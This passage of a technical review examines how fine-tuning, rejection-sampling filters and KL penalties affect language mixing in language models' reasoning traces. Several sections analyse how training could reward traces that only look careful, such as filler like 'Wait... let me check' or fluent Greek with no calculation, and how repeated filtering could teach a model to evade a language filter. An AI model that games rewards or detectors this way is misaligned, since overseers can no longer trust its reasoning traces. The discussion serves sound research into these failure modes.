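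The French and Portuguese results show how this could happen. After fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 25.3% of the French problems correctly, but only 2.9% of its responses were both correct and had at least 90% of their lines in French. Almost nine in ten of its correct responses therefore had more than 10% of their lines in another language, and the proportion was similar for Portuguese. If the training problems produced the same pattern, a reward for correct answers mostly reinforced traces that already mixed languages.

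### Why the results might differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Greek experiment | Accuracy-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Fine-tuning data | Greek traces for Greek questions and English traces for English ones | 500,000 English examples and 10,000 in each target language |
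| Weights trained | LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights | No mention of adapters |
| Learning rate in fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate in reinforcement learning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Amount of reinforcement learning | 2,000 prompts, 16,000 responses | 600 updates, at least 153,600 responses |
| Longest response allowed | 1,536 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

English probably offered little advantage in one experiment and a large one in the other, which would explain both results. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied only the language of the trace, with an early version of their model, accuracy changed by 1.4 points, which is within the noise. In the other experiment, the smaller model averaged about 33% on MMATH after accuracy-only training, when it reasoned mostly in English, and about 27% when training included a small bonus for the target language. If the analysis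 by Barzdukas and colleagues is right, the Greek habit should last and the others should not. Without the language reward, DeepSeek-AI's 7-billion-parameter model lost consistency only slowly and gained little accuracy in mathematics, which places it between these cases.

The Greek run also gave reinforcement learning very few non-Greek traces to compare with Greek ones. It included 800 ordinary Greek questions with eight responses each, or 6,400 traces. If 2% of these were not in Greek, as in the tests, there were only about 130, and many of them were probably mixed rather than fully English. By contrast, 24.1% of the model's responses initially lacked the requested answer line, which gave GRPO plenty of good and bad examples to compare. That share fell to 2.5% in the same run, so the training was strong enough to change the model's behaviour.

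The Greek experiment might have produced a different result with a longer reinforcement learning run or a higher learning rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled at least nine times as many responses, and their learning rate for reinforcement learning was 1/16 of their fine-tuning rate, compared with 1/200 in the Greek experiment.

The data mix may also explain the difference. English made up 91% of the examples in the accuracy-only experiment and each target language less than 2%, so the model had far more practice at reasoning in English. Adapters may also have limited how much training could change the Greek model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos list as one condition of their result that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, had created the habit. That cannot explain the difference on its own, because fine-tuning created the habit in the other experiment too.

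Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Two simple first steps would be to run the Greek experiment for ten times as long and to repeat the other one with equal amounts of English and target-language data. Until then, relying on fine-tuning alone would be unwise. When Wang, Liu and colleagues added the small language bonus to training from the same starting point, it kept their models mostly in the target language.

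### Does fine-tuning first improve accuracy?

Lundin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes the reinforcement learning itself more effective. They trained three Qwen3 models to solve problems in Swahili with GRPO, either directly or after fine-tuning on the translated solutions used for Fikiria. The table shows accuracy on 250 Swahili problems.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Gain from fine-tuning |
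|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.8% | 51.2% | 57.6% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.8% | 53.6% | 65.6% | 12.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 2.0 points |

Only the 14-billion-parameter result is convincing. Each score comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about 3 points. The gain of 2.0 points is smaller than that error, and the gain of 6.4 is smaller than the spread Kirouane and Petrocheilos found when they changed only the seed, although they used different models and tests.

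Lundin and colleagues suggest that without fine-tuning, a smaller model has to learn the output format, answering in Swahili and good reasoning all at once. The format alone could account for much of the gain. Fikiria's reward is zero unless a response has the required tags, and the final test also requires answers in exactly the right form. GPT-4o lost marks in the same test for writing "$18" instead of "18". The comparison measured only answer accuracy, so it does not show whether fine-tuning made the Swahili reasoning more consistent or easier to read.

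### When the examples teach the wrong thing

Fine-tuning can teach a model to write in the target language without teaching it to finish a solution. After fine-tuning, Wang, Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model wrote almost entirely in Japanese but solved only 7.7% of the Japanese problems on MMATH. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-ProX, an easier multilingual test, it got 0.6% right in Japanese and 54.5% in French. The researchers blame severe repetition, which can use up the model's tokens before it gives an answer.

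This may also help explain why Japanese disappeared so completely under the accuracy-only reward, since Japanese traces were rarely correct. But when the reward also included the small language bonus, the same model scored 67.4% on the Japanese questions and still wrote 92% of its lines in Japanese.

Penalizing repetition during generation is a risky alternative. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the penalty suppressed loops but lowered their fine-tuned model's accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 0.4 points for the original model. They conclude that some of the repetition was part of the fine-tuned model's reasoning.

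Translated examples can leave out steps of the original reasoning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a model asked to translate a trace tended to return a tidy summary instead. Suppose the original reads, "Is 91 prime? It isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. What about 7? 7 × 13 = 91, so no." A summary might be, "91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime." The summary is correct and easier to read, but a model that imitates it learns to state the factors without learning how to look for them.

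To measure this, Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored traces from 0 to 1, mostly by whether they showed signs of backtracking and checking and were in flowing prose. The translated human-written explanations in a public set of Greek commonsense questions averaged 0.27. When a model solved the same questions in Greek, its traces averaged 0.68. This is why they translated only the questions in their own corpus. DeepSeek-AI took a greater risk by having DeepSeek-V3 translate and polish existing traces, though the annotators' examples and checks should have reduced that risk.

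It is unclear how much this matters for accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on the 15,607 highest-scoring traces and another on the same number of randomly chosen traces. The two sets had average scores of 0.84 and 0.59, but the models' accuracy was almost identical, at 69.5% and 69.0%. This comparison does not show that tidy summaries are harmless, because even the random set scored far above the translated explanations.

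Fine-tuning can also make a model's choice of reasoning language too rigid. The first version of the Greek Qwen model had seen only Greek traces. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told it to reason in English about Greek questions, it never did so in 1,000 cases, although it still used English when the question was in English. A version of Gpt-OSS-20B with the same kind of training followed the instruction 95% of the time, and the researchers have no explanation for the difference.

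Adding English questions with English traces helped only some models. When instructed to reason in English about Greek questions, the released Qwen model complied on 44.8% of them and the Gpt-OSS model on 62.5%, but two Nemotron models never did. An English-speaking reviewer would therefore have to translate the Nemotron models' traces to check how they handle Greek questions. All four models usually obeyed the opposite instruction, to reason in Greek about an English question.

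Rewarding obedience during reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's rate from 44.8% to 53.9%. Rewarding only correctness and format raised it to 48.8%, and adding a language-consistency reward to those lowered it to 45.9%. The differences are small, but a reward for following the language of the question could plausibly make a model less likely to switch languages when asked, even though Kirouane and Petrocheilos designed theirs to reward following the instruction on such prompts.

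### Copying the style of readable reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token of an example. It does not directly reward the model for doing the reasoning that the example describes. A model could therefore learn to write traces that sound like careful reasoning without reasoning carefully.

DeepSeek-AI deliberately favored cold-start traces that begin by making sense of the problem, include reflection and verification, and use the first person. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". *DeepSeek-R1* gives users' preferences as the main reason for this style and warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The paper adds that the vivid style mostly reflects the company's engineering choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

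DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached each answer through its original trace, and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote that trace to make it more readable, so the rewritten text is also not what led to the answer. If the original contained a useful check in a confusing mixture of languages, the new version might keep the phrase "let me check" but lose the calculation. The filter for correct answers ran before the rewriting, so it would not catch this, but the annotators might if they followed every step.

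Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored their training data in a way that lets a trace rate highly on style alone. The score gives 0.40 for signs of backtracking, 0.25 for signs of verification, 0.25 for flowing prose and up to 0.10 for length. The trace "Wait, that may be wrong. Let me check. Yes, it is right." could earn about 0.90 without containing any mathematics. They used the score only to choose examples, so no model had a direct incentive to exploit it, but a developer who used it as a reward would create that incentive.

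They did find a similar weakness in a draft of their reinforcement learning reward when they tested it, before training, on 28 kinds of deliberately bad response. Fluent Greek with no calculation in it received full marks. They then required each trace to contain an intermediate value other than the final answer. This rules out pure filler, but a model could still meet the requirement by including an irrelevant number.

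A model could copy the style in any of these ways, but none of the experiments shows a cold start causing a model to do so. The wrong-number test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the traces of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs have some effect on their answers. A more direct test would be to insert an arithmetic error just before a phrase such as "let me check" and count how often the model finds it. If the model nearly always confirmed the wrong number, it would have learned to write the phrase without doing the check.

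## Filtering sampled traces and retraining on the rest

In rejection sampling, a developer samples several of a model's responses to each prompt, discards those that fail a test, and fine-tunes on the rest. The test is usually whether the answer is correct, but it can also cover the language of the response. DeepSeek-AI used this kind of filter to prepare its cold-start data, and again on a much larger scale after the first round of reinforcement learning.

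### DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 traces

By this stage the model reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". DeepSeek-AI sampled several traces for each prompt and kept only those with correct answers. It checked some answers with simple rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a reference, which let it include questions left out of the first reinforcement learning stage. It also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, leaving about 600,000 traces.

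DeepSeek-AI went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the 600,000 traces and about 200,000 other examples, instead of continuing to train the model that had written the traces. With the same settings as for the cold start, this took roughly 12,600 to 18,900 updates. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, or 3% of the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1.

The score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 74.0% before this stage to 78.1% after it, but the score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. These figures reflect the whole stage, including the 200,000 other examples. DeepSeek-AI did not report results for a model trained without the language filter, so the filter's own effect is unknown. *DeepSeek-R1* also does not specify how much foreign text made a trace "mixed".

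### Rules in other technical reports

Alibaba's Qwen team has used similar filters for several models. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes excluding responses with code-switching, excessive length or repetition. For the cold start in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team generated traces with QwQ-32B and removed any that gave a wrong answer, were repetitive, relied on guesswork, did not match their summary, resembled a validation question too closely, or showed "inappropriate language mixing or stylistic shifts". *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) likewise rules out "improper language mixing". The words "inappropriate" and "improper" suggest that the team accepts some mixing, which seems sensible because a trace about translation has to quote two languages, but neither report gives a threshold.

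*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports removing every post-training response in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text, to keep the model reasoning in English. Anyone can reproduce this test, but it is fairly lenient with long traces, since a 10,000-character response could include 499 Chinese characters, enough for a few paragraphs. It also does not filter out French or Russian.

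*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) applied a stricter filter to English reasoning data before translating it into 44 languages to train a model called Tiny Aya L2-Thinker. It required the prompt, trace and response all to be in English, and removed any example that switched languages within a document. It also removed traces that discussed translation or named one of the target languages, because translating these could make them inconsistent. *R3S* (2026) filtered traces written directly in the target language. It had Qwen3-8B answer English questions in that language and kept the responses that were both correct and consistent in language.

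Some developers list no language test among their filters. The four filtering steps in *GLM-4.5* (2025) cover format, length and repetition, correct answers, subjective quality, and the use of tools. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes filters for malformed examples, repetition, and phrases such as "our values", which Nvidia used to catch nationalistic narratives in traces from some teacher models.

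### How many mixed traces get through

Suppose that 30% of correct traces mix languages and that the filter misses a tenth of them but never rejects a single-language trace. Of every 100 correct traces, the filter keeps 70 single-language ones and 3 mixed ones, so about 4% of the kept set is still mixed. In a set of 600,000, that would be about 25,000 traces. In general, if *p* is the share of correct traces that mix and *m* is the share of those that the filter misses, the mixed share of the kept set is

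$$q = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

The result depends heavily on how common mixing was to begin with.

| Correct traces that mix | Kept set still mixed, if the filter misses a tenth | Kept set still mixed, if the filter misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 4% | 18% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% |

Language mixing tends to increase with problem difficulty, so the mixed traces that remain will mostly come from hard problems. A low average mixing rate for the whole set could hide this.

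The outcome in the right-hand column is a real possibility when the filter uses the same detector as an earlier language reward. Reinforcement learning would already have reduced the kinds of mixing that the detector recognises, so a larger share of the remaining mixed traces would pass the filter. *DeepSeek-R1* does not specify whether its filter and its language reward shared a detector.

### Why hard prompts drop out

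Even a perfect filter changes which problems the model learns from. Suppose that each response to a hard prompt has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct and that 80% of correct responses mix languages. Without a language filter, the chance that none of 16 responses is correct is (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%. With the filter, each response has only a 1 in 80 chance of being usable, so the chance that none of the 16 is usable is (79/80)¹⁶, or 82%. Getting back to about 36% would take 80 responses.

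The filter removes few correct traces from an easy prompt. If three quarters of the prompt's responses are correct and only 10% of those mix languages, 16 samples produce 10.8 usable traces on average, compared with 12 without the filter. The hard prompt averages 0.2 instead of 1. If the developer keeps every usable trace, the easy prompt supplies 54 times as many as the hard one, up from 12 times without the filter.

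Filtering for correct answers has this effect on its own. *LightReasoner* (2025) sampled one trace for each of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K and kept the correct traces. Between 4,000 and 7,000 problems remained, depending on how capable the model was. A language filter makes this loss of problems worse when the model mixes languages more often on problems it finds hard.

Developers can partly offset this. The Qwen team removed some of the easiest questions by dropping those that another model could answer without written reasoning. When QwQ-32B consistently failed on a question, human annotators assessed its responses. This could recover correct responses that the automatic check had rejected, but it couldn't help if the model had never written one. Developers could also limit the number of traces per prompt, or take more samples only for hard prompts.

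Another option is to repair traces instead of discarding them. *ReasonXL* (2026) describes a corpus of translated reasoning traces in which the translation model had sometimes copied its instructions into the output. The researchers cut out the copied block where enough of the trace remained, which saved 36,452 German samples, and discarded another 18,487. Mixed-language traces are harder to repair because the foreign passage may contain a necessary step. Repairing them would mean translating that passage, as DeepSeek-V3 did for the cold start, with the same risk of losing part of the reasoning.

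It also matters which mixed traces the filter removes. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analysed more than 80,000 reasoning traces and found that dense switching was associated with wrong answers, while accurate switching and a more even mix of languages were associated with correct ones. A filter based on the share of foreign text may therefore remove some of the model's better traces. It would discard a trace that changed language once, halfway through, but could keep one with dozens of stray foreign words. The findings are only correlations, and a developer may reasonably discard a correct trace that its users can't read.

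### Can a model learn to evade a filter?

A language reward can reinforce useful language mixing that its detector misses. DeepSeek-AI's filter could not reinforce such mixing in the model that wrote the 600,000 traces, because the company never trained that model on the filter's decisions.

But the new model learns to imitate every trace that passes the filter, including any that mix languages. Nothing in the training data marks those traces as mistakes, and the rejected traces, which might have served as negative examples, have been discarded. A single round of filtering does limited damage, since the new model should mix languages about as often as its training examples do on similar prompts.

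Repeated rounds are riskier. Suppose that a developer samples from a model, filters the traces, fine-tunes the model on those that remain, and starts again. If the model reproduces its training examples exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a mixed trace by

$$\frac{a_{\text{mixed}}}{a_{\text{single}}} \times m$$

where the two *a* terms are the accuracy of mixed and single-language traces. When the filter misses a random tenth of mixed traces, these would have to be more than ten times as accurate to spread. With equal accuracy, mixing falls from 30% to 4% after one round and to 0.4% after two.

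Filters rarely miss at random, however. Suppose instead that the missed tenth all have their English inside formulas, which the developer strips out before checking the language. The filter removes every other kind of mixing in the first round but passes these traces every time. If they are correct 60% of the time and single-language traces 50%, each round weakly rewards the undetected mixing, and the odds of these traces grow by a factor of 1.2. They start at 3% of all traces and reach about 10% after five rounds and 21% after ten.

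When a developer fine-tunes a model on its own accepted traces, the first update points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for accepted traces and 0 for rejected ones. Unlike GRPO, this fine-tuning does not subtract the group's average reward, so it never directly lowers the probability of a rejected trace.

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3 on its own traces, filtered by rejection sampling, to preserve its reasoning while teaching it to also answer without reasoning. The team doesn't mention a language test in its description of this step, and one round would give the model little time to learn to evade a filter.

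There seem to be no published cases of models learning to evade a language filter through repeated filtering. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) offers a partial analogy. It used rejection sampling to train an agent that had inherited a habit of speaking its private reasoning aloud, with remarks such as "I need to wait for the full sentence". The filter discarded 34% of the agent's new samples for this habit, but a broader detector flagged 61%. If the broader detector caught everything that the filter did, it also flagged 27 of every 66 samples that passed the filter's test for this habit, or 41%. Some of those may have been false alarms, and the figures do not show that filtering made the habit harder to detect. They do suggest that it may be optimistic to assume a filter misses only a tenth of bad traces.

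DeepSeek-AI has since adopted a method that gives a model feedback on traces a filter would discard. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the final model writes its own traces and learns to match the probabilities that specialist teacher models assign to each possible next token. If the teachers would have stayed in Chinese, training penalizes the model at the point where it switches to English. But if the teachers tend to mix languages, the final model learns to mix them too.

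### Mixing in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

Wang and colleagues tested the finished DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in six languages and found that it still mixed languages. They also tested three of its distilled models, smaller models that DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples. The table compares each distilled model with its backbone, the model it started from. Higher entropy means a more varied mix of languages.

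| Prompt language | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after | Qwen2.5-32B, before and after | Llama-3.3-70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| French | 0.48 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.43 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.51 |
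| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.23 |

The DeepSeek-R1 result provides little evidence about how well the filter worked, because DeepSeek-AI ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning afterward. The language mixing it saw then could have arisen during those steps even if every trace that passed the filter had been free of mixing.

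The distilled models are a better test because DeepSeek-AI gave them no reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies language mixing, and the averages support this, but almost all of the increase is in languages other than English and Chinese. For Chinese prompts, the average over the three models fell from 0.14 to 0.11 because of a large drop in the 32-billion-parameter model.

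One would expect this from the training data. Wang and colleagues suspected that the data were mostly in English and Chinese, and *DeepSeek-R1* confirms this for the mathematics and general examples. A filter can only remove bad traces, so it could not give the models practice at reasoning in French or Hindi. A model that has learned to reason at length in two languages may well reason in those two when a question is in a third.

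Wang and colleagues' measure of mixing also limits what their results can show about the filter. They averaged the languages over all of a model's traces before computing the entropy. If half of the traces for French questions were entirely in French and half entirely in English, the entropy would be high even though no trace switched languages. A filter that removes only mixed traces would keep all of them. To catch the English ones, it would have to compare each trace's language with the question's.

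The filter could still have partly failed, since DeepSeek-R1 also switched languages on many of Li and colleagues' Chinese problems, even though Chinese was well represented in the data. Clean examples may not be enough either, since Lin and Jurgens changed how models switch languages by fine-tuning them on tasks that did not demonstrate switching. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with filtered traces and one with unfiltered traces, and compare how often each copy switches languages.

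## Penalising drift from a reference model

A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy saved when reinforcement learning began. Unlike a language reward, a cold start or a filter, it does not require the developer to specify what readable reasoning looks like. If the reference model rarely mixes languages, a model that stays close to it should rarely mix them either. But at the strength DeepSeek-AI used, the penalty barely penalises a permanent switch to English, and it preserves whatever the reference model does, including any mixing.

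### How the penalty works

The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained model π_θ and a reference model π_ref, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}\right]$$

Here *o* is a response sampled from the trained model. A response that is ten times as probable under the trained model as under the reference contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The average over all responses is never negative.

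GRPO multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the quantity it maximises. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 for both DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. Computing the divergence exactly would mean considering every possible response, so GRPO estimates it from the sampled ones. The estimate in *DeepSeek-R1* is

$$\rho - \ln \rho - 1, \quad \text{where } \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi_\theta(o)}$$

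A simpler estimate would be −ln ρ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that GRPO's version also has the right average but varies less from sample to sample.

### What one switch to English costs

Suppose the reference model reasons in English on one Chinese question in 10,000, and the trained model learns to do so every time. The switch adds ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the divergence between the two models. With a coefficient of 0.001, this reduces the reward by 0.009. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so switching increases the total reward if it improves accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points.

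The rest of the trace adds little to this penalty, because the reference model also tends to continue in English once a trace has begun in English. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed how strong this tendency is by inserting the word "Okay", in the language of the question, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. On MMATH, the share of lines in that language rose from 6–8% to 87–99%, depending on the language.

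At a weight of 1, the word-share reward penalises an all-English trace more than 100 times as heavily as the KL penalty does. The word-share reward penalises every foreign word, whereas the KL penalty mainly discourages improbable changes of language. Ten stray English words in a 1,000-word Chinese trace would lower the word share by only 0.01. If the reference model gave each of them a probability of 1 in 10,000, they would add 92 nats to the KL term and reduce the reward by 0.09, ten times the reduction for switching to English for good.

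Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

where *r*(*o*) is the reward for response *o*. If English traces earn 0.02 more than Chinese ones, the odds of English rise by a factor of *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. English would go from one trace in 10,000 to more than 99.99% of them.

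The table shows how the cost of always switching depends on the reference and the coefficient.

| Reference's probability of switching | Cost in nats | Cost at β = 0.001 | Cost at β = 0.01 | Cost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.38 |

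Using a reference model that switches languages less often helps little, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. A cold start that made switching 100 times rarer would add only 4.6 nats to the penalty for a switch. Raising the coefficient helps more, but it also increases the penalty on every other change, including better reasoning. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it does not distinguish a new language from a new method of solving equations.

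### Why GRPO's version is weaker still

The calculation above overstates the penalty's effect in two ways. First, GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but does not divide the penalty. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so any gain in accuracy has at least twice as much weight relative to the penalty. This lowers the break-even gain from 0.9 points to less than 0.5.

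Second, GRPO's estimate has the right average value but the wrong gradient, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows. This matters because the gradient determines how training changes the model. Differentiating the estimate for a single sampled token shows that the penalty reduces the token's advantage *A* to roughly

$$A - \beta(1 - \rho)$$

Since ρ cannot be negative, the penalty cannot subtract more than β. It subtracts about 0.001 whether the reference gives the switch a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a billion. With the correct gradient, it would subtract about 0.009 in the first case. In the earlier hypothetical group of 16 traces, a correct mixed trace had an advantage of 1.29, so even subtracting 0.009 would hardly matter.

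The formula works differently when the model samples a trace that the reference prefers. If 99% of the model's traces are now in English and almost all of the reference's are in Chinese, ρ is about 100 for the choice of Chinese, and the penalty adds about 0.1 to the advantage of that choice. But only one trace in 100 would be in Chinese, so this increase would rarely occur.

When every response to a question is correct, the advantages are all zero, so only the penalty updates the model. It should slowly pull the model back towards the reference's language. But the word-share reward would give the only mixed trace in a group of four an advantage of −1.73, while the penalty subtracts at most 0.001 from any token in that trace.

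### Averaging over tokens

*DeepSeek-R1* applies the estimate to whole responses, but many training programs apply it to each token and average the results. In a 1,000-token trace, a language switch that adds 9.2 nats to the total raises the average by only 0.009, and the apparent penalty falls to 0.000009 of reward.

Averaging the penalty over a trace's tokens makes it look a thousand times weaker, but GRPO usually averages the advantage term over the same tokens. Both shrink by the same factor, so the balance between them does not change. It would change if a developer subtracted the averaged penalty from the reward. The penalty would then barely discourage language switching in a long trace.

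Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO simplifies, usually adds a penalty to the reward at every token without averaging, so a long response can accumulate a large penalty. DeepSeek-AI says this may discourage long reasoning and gives it as one reason for preferring GRPO.

### A reference that moves

DeepSeek-AI also replaced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps during its 10,400 steps of training. The company explains that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

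DeepSeek-R1-Zero still mixed languages despite this penalty. It may have mixed them less than it otherwise would have, but testing that would require an otherwise identical run without the penalty.

When the reference is replaced periodically, the penalty limits how far the model can drift in each period, but not in total. Suppose the coefficient is 0.01, ten times DeepSeek-AI's, and English traces earn 0.02 more than Chinese ones. By Korbak's formula, the odds of English can rise by a factor of *e*², or 7.4, before the penalty stops them. Starting from 1 in 10,000, English would level off at 0.07% of traces. Each new reference lets the odds rise by another factor of 7.4. If every period were long enough for the odds to reach their limit, English would make up 4% of traces after three periods, 69% after five and 94% after six.

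Using *k* periods gives the same limit as using a single fixed reference with a coefficient of β/*k*. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 26 periods, that coefficient is about 0.00004.

If the reference model already mixes languages, the penalty discourages the trained model from stopping. If the reference switches from Chinese to English in 99% of traces, a model that always switches diverges from it by 0.01 nats, and one that never switches diverges by 4.6. At a coefficient of 0.001, never switching lowers the reward by only 0.005, which a language reward would easily outweigh, but at 0.1 the penalty would be a serious obstacle.

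The same process can also help the developer. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference just as often in DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage, but also rewarded the model for staying in the target language. If that reward made traces more consistent, each new reference would have helped preserve the improvement. A developer who wants the penalty itself to prevent mixing should keep a fixed reference that rarely mixes languages.

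### When the penalty slows the right change

Wang, Liu and colleagues had the opposite problem. The rising threshold in Progressive Code-Switching pushes the model away from its mostly English starting point, but they found that an initial KL constraint slowed this change. So they replaced the reference with the current model whenever the divergence passed 0.2, and applied a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

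A penalty too weak to stop a switch to English could still slow a switch to Thai, probably because the starting model had learned from traces in which a random 30% of the lines were in the target language. The language of each line was therefore set independently. If the reference model writes 30% of lines in Thai, each Thai line adds 1.2 nats of divergence, and a 50-line trace entirely in Thai adds 60. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.06 of reward, more than half of the 0.1 bonus for meeting the language threshold. If the reference writes only 10% of lines in Thai, the penalty is 0.12, which exceeds the bonus.

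This can only be part of the explanation, because GRPO's estimate weakens the penalty in practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not give the coefficient of the initial constraint, and that coefficient may have been higher.

Resetting the reference reduces the penalty on progress the model has already made. Once the reference writes 60% of lines in Thai, the penalty for a Thai line is 0.5 nats, down from 1.2, and the penalty for an English line is 0.9, up from 0.4. The penalty then helps keep the model from slipping back into English.

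The threshold of 0.2 is probably an average per token. In a 1,000-token trace, that would amount to 200 nats, enough for more than 20 language switches that the reference model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. A model could therefore change language once, permanently, and stay far below the threshold for a reset.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues removed both the resets and the penalty, performance dropped substantially. They conclude that the two together stabilise training. But a reference has no effect on training without a penalty, so this tested only the penalty. To test the resets, they would have had to keep the penalty and leave the reference fixed. The result suggests that even a weak penalty can be worth including for stability, regardless of its effect on language mixing.

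### Experiments with other coefficients

No published experiment seems to have varied the KL coefficient and measured language mixing. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it measured the format of solutions instead. The researchers trained 150-million-parameter models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions written as Python functions, as code between special tags, and in ordinary English. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers.

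Format is a fairly good stand-in for language. The model chooses it early, usually sticks to it, and can reach the right answer in any of the three formats. The table shows what happened to a model trained on all three.

| Method | Coefficient | Formats after training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.001 | Only Python functions |
| PPO | 0.01 | Mostly Python functions, with some solutions in ordinary English |
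| GRPO | 0.001 | Only Python functions |
| GRPO | 0.01 | Only Python functions |

For models trained on two of the formats, PPO with no penalty gave similar results to PPO with a coefficient of 0.001. This fits the calculation that such a small coefficient makes almost no difference. The stronger penalty preserved some variety under PPO but not under GRPO. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that high coefficients affect GRPO less because it puts the penalty in the loss rather than the reward. The cap on GRPO's gradient would produce this difference.

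The stronger penalty did not reduce PPO's final accuracy, which is encouraging. But most outputs still ended up in the dominant format, so a penalty of this size might keep only some reasoning traces in the prompt's language.

The experiment also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on break-even calculations, because training does not always favour the more rewarding habit. One model had seen twice as many examples of tagged code as an otherwise similar model. It settled on tagged code even though its Python functions were more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy suffered.

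Some developers use no penalty. Lundin and colleagues set the coefficient to zero for their Swahili model, Fikiria. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes translation models that improved just as much without a penalty, although their responses tended to become longer. Neither experiment shows how the penalty affects language mixing.

A direct test would repeat the Ukrainian experiment from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* with a fixed reference and several coefficients. Reasoning in English ended up 8.4 points more accurate than reasoning in Ukrainian with a language reward. If the original model wrote one trace in 100 in English, switching to English would add 4.6 nats of divergence, and a penalty coefficient of about 0.02 would cancel the accuracy gain. With GRPO's estimate of the divergence, the coefficient would probably have to be much higher.

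### Three theorems about drift

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller published a mathematical analysis of drift that suggests a limit on what any such restriction can achieve. They define a model's language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where *P*_human is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for prompt *x*. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the proofs only require it to be fixed. They also assume a finite vocabulary, finite lengths, a reward that depends only on the final answer, and a most likely answer for each prompt. Finally, people and models must give every possible trace and answer some probability, however small.

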